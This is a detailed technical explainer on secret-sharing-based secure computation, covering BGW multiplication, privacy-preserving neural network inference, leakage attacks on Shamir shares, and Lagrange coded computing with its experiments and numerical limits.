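The parties must not send their values 8, 4 and 8 to each other openly, since anyone who saw all three could recover the product. But they can already compute a weighted sum on shares. Each party therefore acts as a dealer for its own value and splits it among all three parties with a new random polynomial of degree T. Everyone applies the weights to the shares received. The parties send their results for the value at 1 to party 1, who interpolates and obtains 4. Party 2 similarly obtains 5 and party 3 obtains 6.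 These are the values of 3 + x, which shares the product with the original degree, so the parties can use them in the next multiplication.

The method needs N ≥ 2T + 1 because the product polynomial has degree 2T, and fewer than 2T + 1 values would not determine it. Colluding parties must therefore be in the minority. No protocol can avoid this limit for every function. Ben-Or and colleagues give the example of two parties who each hold a bit and want to learn only whether at least one of the bits is 1. Unless they rely on limits to each other's computing power, they cannot do this without one of them revealing more than the answer. When some parties are dishonest, the protocol needs more than two thirds of all parties to be honest.

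Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård found essentially the same results independently. The 1988 BGW paper was an extended abstract that left out many details, and Asharov and Lindell (2011) wrote out the argument in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*.

Parties can carry out independent multiplications at the same time, in a fixed number of communication rounds. The total number of rounds therefore depends on the longest chain of multiplications, not on how many there are. Computing ab + cd takes one layer of multiplications, and computing abcd takes two, one for ab and cd and another for their product.

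The parties can also skip the reduction and let the degree grow. To compute a polynomial f of the secrets, each party applies f to its shares and sends back one number, and deg(f)·T + 1 answers determine the result. This takes a single round but many more parties. With T = 10, a product of two secrets needs 21 parties, and a product of eight needs 81. Repeated squaring quickly becomes impractical, because ten squarings give degree 1,024, which requires 1,025 parties even for T = 1. Ben-Or and colleagues mention a compromise in which the parties reduce the degree only when it is about to exceed N − 1. Lagrange coded computing combines the one-round method with packed data.

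### Running a neural network on shares

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which compute weighted sums, and simple non-linear functions applied to each number separately. If servers hold shares of a user's image and the network's weights are public, the servers can compute a linear layer without communicating.

Often the owner of the network wants to keep the weights secret too. Each term of the weighted sum is then a product of two secrets. The products and their sum all have degree 2T, so the servers can add the products locally and reduce the degree only once, at the end. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs then requires a thousand reductions instead of a million, all in the same round of communication.

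Fractions also complicate multiplication. With three fractional bits, the servers encode 1.25 as 10 and 1.375 as 11. The product 110 represents 1.71875 but has six fractional bits, so the servers must divide it by 8 and round to restore three. Field division does not round, so the servers need a separate protocol for truncation, the removal of the extra bits.

The usual non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. To compute it, the servers must test whether a number lies in the half of the field that represents negative numbers, without seeing the number. No low-degree polynomial computes this test exactly over a large field, so the protocols work on secret-shared bits and take several rounds of communication.

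Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, measured such a system on several neural networks, including VGG16, a relatively deep image classifier. They started from a 2024 system by Liu and colleagues, which keeps every number in its own Shamir sharing. That system supported many parties, while most earlier ones supported at most four, but on deep networks it sent so much data that it became slow over long-distance connections.

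Both systems reduce the degree more efficiently than BGW. Before the inputs arrive, the servers prepare two sharings of the same random number r, one of degree 2d and one of degree d. To multiply, each server adds its degree-2d share of r to its product share and sends the result to server 1. Server 1 recovers the product plus r, which looks random, and shares it again with degree d. Each server then subtracts its degree-d share of r to get a degree-d share of the product.

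For the product 3 in the example, suppose r = 6. Server 1 sees 3 + 6 = 9 and deals new shares of it, perhaps 10, 11 and 12. If the three servers' shares of r are 11, 16 and 4, subtracting them leaves the servers with 16, 12 and 8, which lie on the line 3 − 4x and are therefore shares of 3. With 21 servers, this method takes about 40 messages per multiplication, while BGW's re-sharing step alone takes 420.

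Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary sharings with packed ones. They packed values within the computation for a single image, because packing several users' images together gains nothing when only one image is waiting. A convolutional layer applies many filters to the same image, so they packed the weights at the same position of K filters into one sharing and K copies of each pixel into another. Each server can then multiply a pixel by all K weights with one multiplication. Where a layer adds a border of zeros around the image, the servers can create the packed zeros without communicating.

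In fully connected layers, each packed product leaves K partial results that still have to be added together, which would normally require another exchange between the servers. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having server 1, which already receives the masked partial results, add them up, pack K finished outputs into a new sharing and send that out. To remove the masks afterwards, the servers need random numbers prepared in advance, whose sums they also hold as shares. Once these are ready, multiplying a vector by a matrix takes a single round. ReLU still takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number's length in bits, but the servers can now process K numbers together.

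Compared with the system of Liu and colleagues, the packed version reduced total communication by a factor of up to 6.8. Traffic fell by a factor of up to 11.2 during the computation and up to 5.9 in the preparation phase. Running time improved less, with the computation at most 2.6 times faster and the whole process at most 1.8 times faster. This is plausible because packing makes messages smaller but doesn't remove the wait for each round. VGG16 ran reliably on the new system, while the older one ran out of memory on the same machines.

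These are best cases, and packing reduces the number of colluding servers the system can withstand. Multiplication with polynomials of degree d requires N ≥ 2d + 1 servers, so 21 servers can use polynomials of degree at most 10. The system then withstands ten colluding servers without packing, but only seven when each sharing holds four numbers. It also assumes that every server follows the protocol.

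### One bit from every share

Shamir's proof assumes that an attacker knows some shares completely and nothing about the others. A real attacker might instead learn a little about every share, for example by measuring how long each machine takes or how much power it draws. Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin formally defined this threat in 2018. In their definition, the attacker chooses any function of each share and receives a few bits of output.

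The threat is most serious in fields of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Programmers like these fields because their elements are strings of bits, and addition works bit by bit, without carrying. The smallest useful example has four elements, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The element 01 acts as the number 1, and the multiplication rules are 10·10 = 11, 10·11 = 01 and 11·11 = 10.

Let the secret be 10 and the dealer's random coefficient 11. With T = 1, the shares at the points 01, 10 and 11 are 01, 11 and 00. A single two-bit share reveals nothing about the secret, but an attacker can recover the entire secret from one bit of information about each of the three shares. Suppose the attacker learns the first bit of the first share (0), the second bit of the second share (1) and the sum of the two bits of the third share (0). Adding the last two gives 1, the first bit of the secret, and adding the first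 and third gives 0, the second bit.

To see why this always works, write the secret as the bits s₁s₀, and let a₁ be the first bit of the random coefficient. The three leaked bits are then s₁ + a₁, s₀ + a₁ and s₁ + s₀ + a₁. All three contain a₁, so adding any two removes it.

Guruswami and Wootters discovered the general method in 2016 while studying storage. They wanted to restore a lost block of a Reed–Solomon code by reading a small part of many other blocks instead of the whole of a few. The secret is one more symbol of the code, so a method that repairs a lost symbol also recovers a secret. *Systematic Derivation of Leakage in Massey Secret Sharing Schemes* (Aoutouf and Augot, 2026) gives a form of the condition that, for one-bit leaks in a field with 2^m elements, becomes N − T ≥ 2^(m−1). With one-byte shares, 255 parties and a threshold of 128, an attacker who obtains the right bit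 from each party learns the whole secret byte. Those bits total 255, whereas 127 complete shares, or 1,016 bits, reveal nothing.

Five parties with one-byte shares are still vulnerable, even though they do not meet this condition. The secret is a sum of shares, each multiplied by its Lagrange coefficient, and in characteristic 2 the first bit of a sum is the sum of the first bits. An attacker who learns the first bit of each multiplied share from any T + 1 parties can therefore compute the first bit of the secret.

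Computing on shares can help an attacker who sees leaked bits. *On the Leakage of Massey Secret Sharing Schemes under Linear Computations* (Aoutouf and Augot, 2026) considers parties who add two shared secrets and leak one bit from each of their two original shares and one from the result. For a broad family of schemes that includes Shamir's, a randomised attack on a single secret worked for thresholds up to N/m − 1, where N is the number of parties and m is the number of bits per share. The addition raises this limit to 3N/(2m). With 60 parties and one-byte shares, the highest vulnerable threshold rises from 6 to 11. However, a plain addition doesn't help the attacker if every party leaks the same function of all three shares, which is the more realistic case.

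Arithmetic modulo a large prime offers better protection. The last bit of a sum modulo p depends on whether the sum wrapped around, so the leaked last bits alone do not determine it. Proving that the leaked bits reveal nothing useful has been difficult. The first result on one-bit leaks, in 2018, required the threshold to be at least 0.907 of the number of parties, and later work gradually lowered the fraction to 0.668. None of these results covered BGW, where the threshold can be at most (N + 1)/2 because colluding parties must be in the minority.

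That changed in October 2026, when Nguyen (2026), in *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*, proved security for thresholds slightly below one half of the number of shares. Sun and Wootters proved this independently. Nguyen's explicit bound was only 10⁻¹⁴ below one half. A month later, Zhang, Wang and Kong (2026), in *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience*, lowered it to 0.489. Benhamouda and colleagues conjectured that any fixed positive fraction is enough, but this is still open, for instance at one third.

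A prime modulus cannot protect against arbitrarily large leaks. Nguyen cites an attack by Boudgoust and Simkin that works in any finite field and recovers the secret from about log₂(T + 1) bits per share, plus a constant. With a threshold of 128, the attack uses about seven bits plus the constant from each share, which might be 61 bits long.

The positive results also hold only when the number of parties is sufficiently large. Nguyen proved resistance to several leaked bits per share for thresholds above one half, but at a threshold of three quarters, the formula allows one whole bit of leakage per share only when there are at least 2⁹⁶ parties. The system of Zhang and colleagues works modulo primes such as 2⁶¹ − 1, which rules out the attack of Guruswami and Wootters. However, the positive results do not settle how much leakage a group of a few dozen servers can withstand.

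## Lagrange coded computing

Coded computing gives each worker a mixture of data blocks instead of a single block, so the coordinator can recover the full result from only some of the answers. Yu and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 2015 that applied error-correcting codes to distributed machine learning. For example, to multiply a large matrix by a vector, a coordinator can split the matrix into an upper half A₁ and a lower half A₂, and have three workers multiply A₁, A₂ and A₁ + A₂ by the vector. If the first entries of their answers are 6, 10 and 16, and the first answer never arrives, the coordinator can recover the 6 as 16 − 10. With K blocks and more than K workers, the coordinator can mix the blocks using a Reed–Solomon code and recover the result from any K answers.

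This works because multiplying by a fixed vector is linear, so the answer for a mixture is the same mixture of the separate answers. Multiplying two matrices that are both split into blocks takes another method. The polynomial codes that Yu and two co-authors published in 2017 give the worker at point x the mixtures A₁ + A₂x and B₁ + B₂x². The worker returns their product,

A₁B₁ + A₂B₁x + A₁B₂x² + A₂B₂x³,

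and any four such answers determine the four block products.

Lagrange coded computing (LCC) extends this approach to any polynomial function of the data, and it can also keep the data secret from the workers. *A Scalable Approach for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Machine Learning* (So, Guler and Avestimehr, 2020) points out that LCC's encoding is the same as packed secret sharing.

### The scheme step by step

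Suppose a coordinator wants the squares of 4 and 6 modulo 11, without showing either number to the workers. It picks a random number, say 9, and finds the polynomial u of degree at most 2 that takes the values 4, 6 and 9 at the points 1, 2 and 3. Lagrange's formula gives

u(z) = 6z² + 6z + 3 modulo 11.

The coordinator then evaluates u at eight more points and sends one value to each of eight workers. Each worker squares its value as if it were ordinary data and returns the result.

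| Worker's point | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Returned square | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The workers at 8 and 9 happen to store 6 and 4, the same numbers as the data, but they cannot detect the match.

The answers are values of u(z)², a polynomial of degree 4, so any five correct answers determine it. Interpolation gives 3z⁴ + 6z³ + 6z² + 3z + 9. Its value at 1 is 5, which is u(1)², the square of the first data block (16 modulo 11). Its value at 2 is 3, the square of the second block (36 modulo 11).

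Lagrange coefficients give the same values directly. If the workers at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7 respond first, the coefficients for the point 1 are 2, 5, 2, 6 and 8, and the weighted sum of the workers' results is 104, which is 5 modulo 11.

In practice, each block is a large matrix and the prime is much larger. Each matrix entry has its own polynomial, and all the polynomials use the same points. The function f can add and multiply matrix entries in any combination, and its degree is the largest number of data entries multiplied together in any term. The encoding does not depend on f, so the coordinator can encode a dataset once and later have the workers compute several functions on it.

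### How many workers it takes

LCC works whenever the number of workers satisfies

N ≥ (K + T − 1)·deg(f) + S + 2A + 1.

The polynomial u passes through K data blocks and T random blocks, so its degree is at most K + T − 1. Applying f gives a polynomial of degree at most (K + T − 1) deg(f), and the coordinator needs one more answer than that to interpolate it. It needs S additional workers to tolerate S that fail to answer, and two more for each dishonest worker, because it must find the false answers as well as replace them. In the example, K = 2, T = 1 and deg(f) = 2, so decoding takes 4 + 1 = 5 answers. The other three workers allow for one missing and one dishonest worker.

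Each additional worker therefore lets the coordinator tolerate one more missing worker, regardless of the dataset's size. Protecting against one more colluding worker requires deg(f) additional workers, as does splitting the data into one more block.

Copying usually takes more workers. To tolerate one missing and one dishonest worker by majority vote, the coordinator needs four copies of each block, because only three answers may arrive and one of them may be false. Two blocks then take eight workers, as many as in the example, but every worker sees the data in its block. LCC without the random block needs only six workers.

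However, copying is better when there are many blocks, few workers and no need for secrecy. LCC needs at least 19 answers to square ten blocks, whereas with copying, ten workers can square one block each. When T = 0 and N is below K·deg(f) − 1, Yu and colleagues recommend copying, which they treat as a variant of LCC.

### Why colluding workers learn nothing

Each stored value is a weighted sum of the data blocks and the random blocks. With data X₁ and X₂ and random block Z, the worker at 4 stores X₁ + 8X₂ + 3Z modulo 11. Since Z is uniformly random and its weight is not zero, 3Z masks the data, and the stored value reveals nothing about X₁ or X₂.

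For larger T, it helps to arrange the weights in an encoding matrix with a row for each block and a column for each worker. The bottom T rows contain the weights of the random blocks. Any T colluding workers correspond to T columns, whose bottom T rows form a square matrix. If this matrix has an inverse, the random blocks perfectly mask the colluders' data.

To show that the square matrix is invertible, suppose that the data blocks are all zero and some choice of random blocks gives every colluder a zero. The polynomial u is then zero at the K data points and at the colluders' T points. Its degree is at most K + T − 1, so with K + T roots it must be the zero polynomial, and the random blocks must all be zero. No non-zero choice of random blocks therefore gives every colluder a zero, so the matrix is invertible.

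Multiplying a uniformly random list by an invertible matrix gives another uniformly random list. That second list masks the part of the colluders' values that depends on the data, so the secrecy is unconditional.

The proof requires the workers' points to differ from the data points, because a worker at point 1 would receive the first block itself. A worker at point 3 would be harmless, since it would receive only the random block.

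As with any packed sharing, a group of more than T workers learns something about the data. In the example, the workers at 0 and 4 could together narrow the 121 possible pairs of data values to 11.

### When no scheme can do better

Yu and colleagues also proved that LCC makes the best possible use of its workers under two sets of conditions. Both assume linear encoding, in which each worker stores a weighted sum of data blocks and random blocks, as in LCC.

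A multilinear function, such as the product of two matrices, is linear in each of its arguments separately. For such functions, no scheme with linear encoding can tolerate a combination of missing, dishonest and colluding workers that LCC cannot. The proof works by choosing values for one argument so that some workers store zero for it. These workers then return zero whatever the other arguments are, so the remaining workers must be able to supply the result by themselves. Repeating this for each argument gives a minimum number of workers. The proof covers dishonest workers because, as with error-correcting codes, a scheme that tolerates S missing and A dishonest workers can always tolerate S + 2A missing ones instead.

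The other result covers all polynomials, but only when no worker is dishonest and the decoding is linear too. The field must also have characteristic zero, like the real numbers, or a characteristic larger than deg(f). (For arithmetic modulo a prime, the characteristic is that prime.) The proof converts f into a multilinear function of the same degree. For f(x) = x², it uses

f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) = 2ab.

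Any linear scheme for computing squares can therefore also compute products, so it needs at least as many workers as a scheme for products. This argument fails in a field of characteristic 2, where 2ab is zero, and the theorem's claim fails there too. Squaring is additive in such a field, so the workers' answers are values of a polynomial in z² of degree only K + T − 1. Three answers would be enough for the example instead of five.

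Neither result shows that eight workers is the minimum for the example, because squaring isn't multilinear and the example allows for one dishonest worker. Without that allowance, the second result applies and confirms that six workers is the minimum for linear schemes.

### Less work per party than BGW, but more parties

In the one-round version of BGW, which lets the degree grow, the coordinator shares each of the K blocks separately with Shamir's scheme, using T random blocks for each. Every worker stores a share of every block and applies f to each of its K shares. LCC uses T random blocks in total, and each worker stores one coded block and applies f once. This reduces the total randomness and each worker's storage and computation by a factor of K.

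In return, LCC needs more workers. One-round BGW needs deg(f)·T + 1, while LCC needs deg(f)·(K + T − 1) + 1. (A table in the paper by Yu and colleagues gives BGW's minimum as deg(f)·(T + 1), but the text has the correct figure.) With ten blocks, five colluding workers and a function of degree 2, BGW needs 11 workers and LCC needs 29. The BGW workers evaluate f 110 times in total, and the LCC workers 29 times.

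If 29 machines are available, BGW can run on two groups of 11, with each group handling half of the blocks. Each worker then evaluates f five times, so LCC's advantage per worker falls from a factor of ten to five. With degree reduction, BGW needs only 2T + 1 workers, but they have to communicate with each other during the computation, which LCC workers never do.

### Linear regression on forty machines

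Yu and colleagues tested LCC on Amazon's EC2 cloud by training linear regression models, which predict a number as a weighted sum of features. For a data block X_k and weights w, the part of the gradient that changes from step to step is X_kᵀX_k·w. X_k appears twice in this product, so the function has degree 2 in the data.

The experiments used 40 workers, synthetic data and 100 training steps. LCC split the data into K = 4 blocks and added no random blocks, so the coordinator needed 2·3 + 1 = 7 answers and could ignore the 33 slowest workers. Yu and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. In the uncoded method, each worker processed a fortieth of the data, so the coordinator had to wait for all 40. In gradient coding, each worker stored ten of the 40 original pieces and returned a mixture of their gradients. The third method multiplied by the data matrix and then by its transpose,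 in two separate coded rounds. The table gives total running times in seconds.

| Method | Answers needed | 8,000 examples, 7,000 features | Same data, added delays | 160,000 examples, 500 features, added delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoded | 40 | 24.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient coding | 31 | 8.5 | 16.8 | 11.6 |
| Two coded rounds | 8 per round | 3.6 | 5.6 | 57.5 |
| LCC | 7 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

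LCC was 6.8 to 13.4 times faster than the uncoded method and 2.4 to 4.3 times faster than gradient coding. It ranged from 1% faster to 12.7 times faster than the two-round method. The two-round method did badly when the number of examples was largest because its workers had to send vectors with one entry per example, whereas LCC's workers sent vectors with one entry per feature.

The added delays account for much of LCC's speed advantage over the uncoded method. In the last two columns, each worker had a 5% chance of a half-second delay at every step. With 40 workers, at least one is delayed in 87% of steps, which adds about 44 seconds to a method that waits for all of them. In the run without added delays, LCC was still 6.8 times faster, and the uncoded method spent nearly all of its time on communication.

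The experiment tested tolerance of slow workers, but not secrecy or resistance to dishonest workers. No worker returned false results, and the machines used ordinary decimal arithmetic instead of a finite field. Four workers stored original data blocks because their points coincided with the data points, which is harmless only if the data doesn't need to be kept secret from the workers.

Seven answers may not be the minimum for this task either. The optimality theorem assumes that workers apply f itself to what they store. For workers that can compute any function of what they store, Yu and colleagues proved only that at least four answers are necessary.

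### Training on hidden data

*CodedPrivateML* (So, Güler et al., 2019) uses LCC to train a logistic regression model on hidden data. A data owner, such as a hospital, rents N cloud machines that follow the protocol but may collude. Logistic regression assigns an example to one of two classes. It converts a weighted sum of the example's features, z, into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since the sigmoid is not a polynomial, *CodedPrivateML* replaces it with a fitted straight line.

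The hospital encodes its dataset once, but it must also hide the model, because the weights after each training step carry information about the data. At every step, it encodes the weights w with a second polynomial v that equals w at all K data points and is random at T further points. Each worker combines its piece of the data with its piece of the weights. This computation uses the data twice and the weights once, so it has degree 3, and the coordinator needs 3(K + T − 1) + 1 answers.

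Before encoding, the hospital has to round the weights to integers. Always rounding to the nearest integer could introduce a consistent error, so the system rounds at random. For example, it rounds 2.25 down to 2 with probability 0.75 and up to 3 with probability 0.25, which gives the correct value on average. Using this property, So and colleagues proved that training converges, up to an error that depends on the precision of the rounding.

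The model was trained on 12,396 images to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens. After 25 steps, it classified 95.04% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.98% for ordinary logistic regression. With 40 workers, training took 126 seconds with T = 1 and 13 data blocks, and 223 seconds with T = 7 and seven blocks. A BGW-style protocol took 4,305 seconds, which is 34.1 times as long as the first setting and 19.4 times as long as the second.

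The comparison favours LCC, because the BGW-style protocol protected the data against 19 colluding workers. To protect against one, BGW needs groups of only three workers. The 40 machines could have formed 13 such groups, each with a thirteenth of the data, the same share that each worker processed in the faster LCC version. Both LCC versions used all their redundancy for secrecy and smaller blocks, so they needed results from all 40 workers, and a single missing worker would have stopped the training.

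### Training without a trusted coordinator

CodedPrivateML needs a coordinator that is allowed to see all the data. Hospitals that want to train a joint model may have nobody they trust with this role. In COPML, which So, Guler and Avestimehr designed for this case, N data owners do the coordinator's work together on secret shares.

Each owner first splits its data among all the others with Shamir's scheme. LCC encoding is a weighted sum with public weights, so the owners can compute it on their shares. Each then sends every other owner one share of that owner's encoded block. Each owner uses the shares it receives to recover its own encoded block, which reveals nothing about the original data. It computes the gradient on this block and distributes shares of the result. Decoding is also a weighted sum, so the owners can decode on shares too, and nobody sees the gradient.

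Updating the model requires multiplying by a small fraction, which the owners do with a truncation protocol like the one for neural networks on shares. They reveal only the final model. The random blocks must be unknown to everyone. The paper suggests that an outside service could supply them in advance, which would bring back a trusted party, or that the owners could generate them with a pseudorandom method.

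So and colleagues compared COPML with two earlier protocols at the same level of secrecy. To make the comparison fairer than in the 2019 paper, they divided the parties in the earlier protocols into three groups, each with a third of the data. The experiments ran for 50 training steps on EC2, with up to 50 parties and an average bandwidth of 40 megabits per second. COPML was up to 8.6 times faster than the better of the two protocols at learning to distinguish photos of planes and cars, and up to 16.4 times faster on handwritten fours and nines.

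With 50 parties and T = 7, the photo task took 916 seconds with COPML, 7,915 seconds with the faster of the two earlier protocols and 22,384 seconds with the other, BGW. Most of COPML's advantage over the faster one came from communication, which fell from 6,812 seconds to 654, while computation fell from 914 seconds to 240. Parties in the earlier protocols have to exchange new shares after multiplications, whereas COPML's parties multiply encoded data locally. COPML classified 80.45% of the photos correctly, slightly less than the 81.75% of ordinary logistic regression, and both reached 97.5% on the digits.

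Adding parties speeds up training only up to a point. Each party processes a smaller block, but the parties must produce more encoded blocks. On a small dataset, the extra encoding eventually takes longer than the computation it saves. Consistent with this, the speedup was larger on the dataset with more features.

### Deeper models and later uses

Neural networks are harder because the degree grows with every layer. In a network that squares its values after each hidden layer, with both weights and data encoded, the first weighted sum has degree 2, and squaring raises it to 4. The second layer's weights raise it to 5, squaring raises it to 10, and the output layer's weights raise it to 11. With K + T − 1 = 16, as in COPML's largest runs, computing the output of this two-hidden-layer network would require 177 parties, even before computing any gradients. Wang and Raviv (2022), in *Breaking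 Blockchain's Communication Barrier with Coded Computation*, faced the same problem when they used LCC to check transactions, and had to replace the standard signatures and hash functions with ones that are polynomials of manageable degree.

The parties can reduce the degree between layers, but the usual method has every party send a message to every other, so traffic grows with the square of the number of parties. *Scalable Multi-Round Multi-Party Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training* (Lu, Basaran and Güler, 2024) makes this growth linear for networks with squaring layers. The parties prepare shared randomness before training, when the network is less busy, so that during training they can broadcast values instead of sending each recipient a different message. Lu and colleagues report the same accuracy and tolerance for colluding and missing parties as before. Zhou's *Scalable Privacy-Preserving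 Neural Network Training over Z2k via RMFE-Based Packing* also trains neural networks on packed shares, but replaces the prime field with an extension of arithmetic modulo a power of two, the arithmetic that processors already use.

LCC has become a component of other systems. *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms* (2026) lists five variants of LCC, including one for real numbers and one with verifiable results. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) uses LCC as a form of threshold secret sharing among clients, some of whom may be dishonest. In *SVAFD* (2025), clients use LCC to share the work of combining their models' outputs, which federated learning usually leaves to the server.

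*GenomeOcean Anywhere* (Yang and Liu, September 2026) applies LCC to a much larger model than those in these training experiments. The system runs an existing 15-billion-parameter model for DNA sequences in volunteers' web browsers. Each of the model's 24 layers has eight subnetworks called experts and uses two of them for each token of DNA. The experts contain 96% of the parameters. A trusted coordinator, which can be the user's own computer, runs the rest.

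Yang and Liu showed that splitting the work among volunteers doesn't hide the DNA. From a single input to an expert, an attacker could identify the token at least 92% of the time at any layer. They therefore encoded each input with one random block (K = 1 and T = 1) and sent the pieces to three workers. The workers compute only the linear parts of an expert, which have degree 1, so the coordinator can decode the result from any two answers. It then applies the non-linear function itself and encodes the output for a second linear step.

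The attacker did no better against the encoded inputs than by always guessing the most common token. The secrecy is imperfect because the system works with real numbers, but at the chosen noise level, the data one worker receives reveals at most 0.92 of the 12 bits needed to identify a token. Encoding changed the model's predictions less than switching between two standard implementations of the model did. When Yang and Liu shut down one of the three workers during a run, the computation continued without slowing down.

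Generating a token took 220 milliseconds with encoding and 93 without. It took 376 milliseconds when the coordinator also sent requests to all eight experts to hide which ones it was using. With K = 1, the encoding does not divide the work, so each of the three workers does as much as a single worker would without encoding. The three browsers shared one graphics processor, so these times exclude the delays between distant volunteers. Each token needs two exchanges per layer, or 48 in total, so a round trip of 40 milliseconds would add almost two seconds of waiting per token.

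## Real numbers and functions that are not polynomials

Lagrange coded computing gives exact results and perfect secrecy because it works in a finite field and computes polynomials of low degree. Most machine-learning models meet neither condition. They use real numbers, and between their weighted sums they apply functions that are not polynomials, such as ReLU, which has a corner at zero, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities using exponentials and division. A coordinator can fit such a model into a finite field by rounding its numbers and replacing these functions with polynomials. It can also compute with real numbers and accept a small leak of information, a small error or both.

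### Encoded numbers grow

Fixed-point encoding with three fractional bits scales every number by 8, so 1.25 becomes 10. Squaring this code gives 100, which has six fractional bits. Two more squarings give 10,000 and then 100,000,000, which has 24 fractional bits and represents 1.25⁸, or about 5.96. The modulus must now exceed 200 million to hold this value without wraparound, and a fourth squaring raises the code to 10¹⁶.

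Servers that compute on secret shares can cut off the extra bits after each multiplication by exchanging messages. LCC's workers don't communicate with each other, and rounding is not a low-degree polynomial, so the extra bits stay until the end. The prime p therefore has to be large enough to hold the final result with these bits. For fast arithmetic on a 64-bit processor, p should also be below 2³², so that the product of two field elements fits into 64 bits.

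*Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr, 2020) studies this limit for the matrix product XᵀX, which appears in linear regression. With 100,000 examples and entries of about 1, the largest results are about 100,000. The encoding multiplies them by the square of the scale, and the product must stay below 2³¹, half the modulus. The scale can then be at most 146, which leaves seven fractional bits. In the paper's experiments, LCC's error rose sharply once the number of examples passed a threshold, and a larger prime only raised that threshold.

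### Polynomials in place of activations

To use LCC on a neural network, the designer must also replace each activation function with a polynomial. Between −1 and 1, the parabola that fits ReLU best is x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16, with an error of at most 1/16. At x = 10, however, it gives about 55 instead of 10. The designer must either keep the inputs within a narrow range or use a polynomial of higher degree, which requires more workers.

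Squaring is the lowest-degree nonlinear replacement for a non-polynomial activation function, but the degree still doubles with every layer, and grows faster still if the weights are hidden too. With K = 4 data blocks and T = 1, LCC needs 4·deg(f) + 1 answers.

| Layers of squaring | Degree, public weights | Answers needed | Degree, hidden weights | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 17 |
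| 2 | 4 | 17 | 10 | 41 |
| 3 | 8 | 33 | 22 | 89 |
| 4 | 16 | 65 | 46 | 185 |

These counts assume that every worker responds and is honest. Three layers with public weights would need 109 answers if they used polynomials of degree 3 instead of squares. Without secrecy, four workers could process the four blocks directly.

Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, accept polynomial replacements for simple functions such as the sigmoid in logistic regression, but consider it infeasible, in theory and in practice, to approximate a whole deep network with a single polynomial. Finite-field methods therefore keep perfect secrecy but restrict which functions they can compute, unless the parties communicate between layers to reduce the degree.

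### Interpolation magnifies rounding errors

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. This avoids wraparound, but every stored number has a small rounding error, and interpolation can magnify it. Suppose 11 workers sit at equally spaced points and the coordinator wants the value halfway between the first two. The Lagrange coefficients add up to 1, but some are as large as 5 in absolute value, with alternating signs. Their absolute values add up to about 25, so if every worker's answer is off by 0.001, the result can be off by about 0.025.

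The table shows the worst such factor anywhere between the first and last points. Chebyshev points are the horizontal positions of points spaced equally around a semicircle, so they are closer together near both ends of the interval.

| Degree of the polynomial | Equally spaced points | Chebyshev points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 11,000 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 24 million | 3.2 |
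| 64 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 |

With public weights, K = 4 and T = 1, LCC has to interpolate a polynomial of degree 32 for three layers of squaring and degree 64 for four. The usual 64-bit floating-point format has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, which interpolation at degree 64 with equally spaced points can amplify until the error is larger than the result.

Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali (2020), in *Berrut Approximated Coded Computing*, trace the problem to binomial coefficients. For 21 equally spaced points, each Lagrange coefficient has a binomial factor that rises from 1 for the outermost points to 184,756 for the middle one. Near the ends of the interval, the formula therefore gives far too much weight to answers from distant points. Chebyshev points keep these factors from growing exponentially only if all the workers answer, because the points that remain after some workers drop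 out may be badly spaced.

Another good arrangement of points is the N-th roots of unity, which are equally spaced on the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. If all N workers return results, recovering the polynomial's coefficients from its values at these points does not magnify relative errors. If S workers are missing, the bound on magnification that Soleymani and colleagues use grows like N^(S+6), which is steep but not exponential in N.

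### Analog Lagrange coded computing

Analog LCC places the workers at the roots of unity. The data blocks and random blocks are the values of one polynomial at equally spaced points on a larger circle of radius β. The coordinator needs as many answers as in ordinary LCC, and the function must still be a polynomial.

The secrecy is weaker, because no probability distribution is uniform over all the real numbers. Analog LCC draws its random blocks from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with a large standard deviation. Suppose a party hides a number between −1 and 1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1,000, and an observer sees 2,500. That value is about 0.5% more likely if the hidden number is 1 than if it is −1, so the observer has learned a little about the number. On average, the observer learns at most 0.0000007 bits.

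Such leaks can add up. If the party hides the same number a million times with fresh noise, an observer can average the results to reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1,000 to 1. Soleymani and colleagues proved a similar limit on the leak to T colluding workers. This limit shrinks with the square of the ratio of the largest data value to the noise.

More noise improves secrecy but reduces accuracy, because the noise uses up the available digits. A format with seven significant digits rounds 1,234,567 + 0.3 to 1,234,567. Increasing β also lowers the bound on the leak and reduces accuracy, because the coordinator has to evaluate the decoded polynomial further from the workers' points, which multiplies an error in its highest coefficient by β^d. For d = 14, this factor is about 4 at β = 1.1 and 16,384 at β = 2.

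Soleymani and colleagues measured the effect by computing XᵀX with K = 5, T = 3 and 15 workers, all of which had to respond. The noise was several hundred thousand times larger than the data. The relative error was about 0.003% at β = 1.1, 0.05% at β = 1.5 and 2% at β = 2. The error hardly changed between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the range in which ordinary LCC failed.

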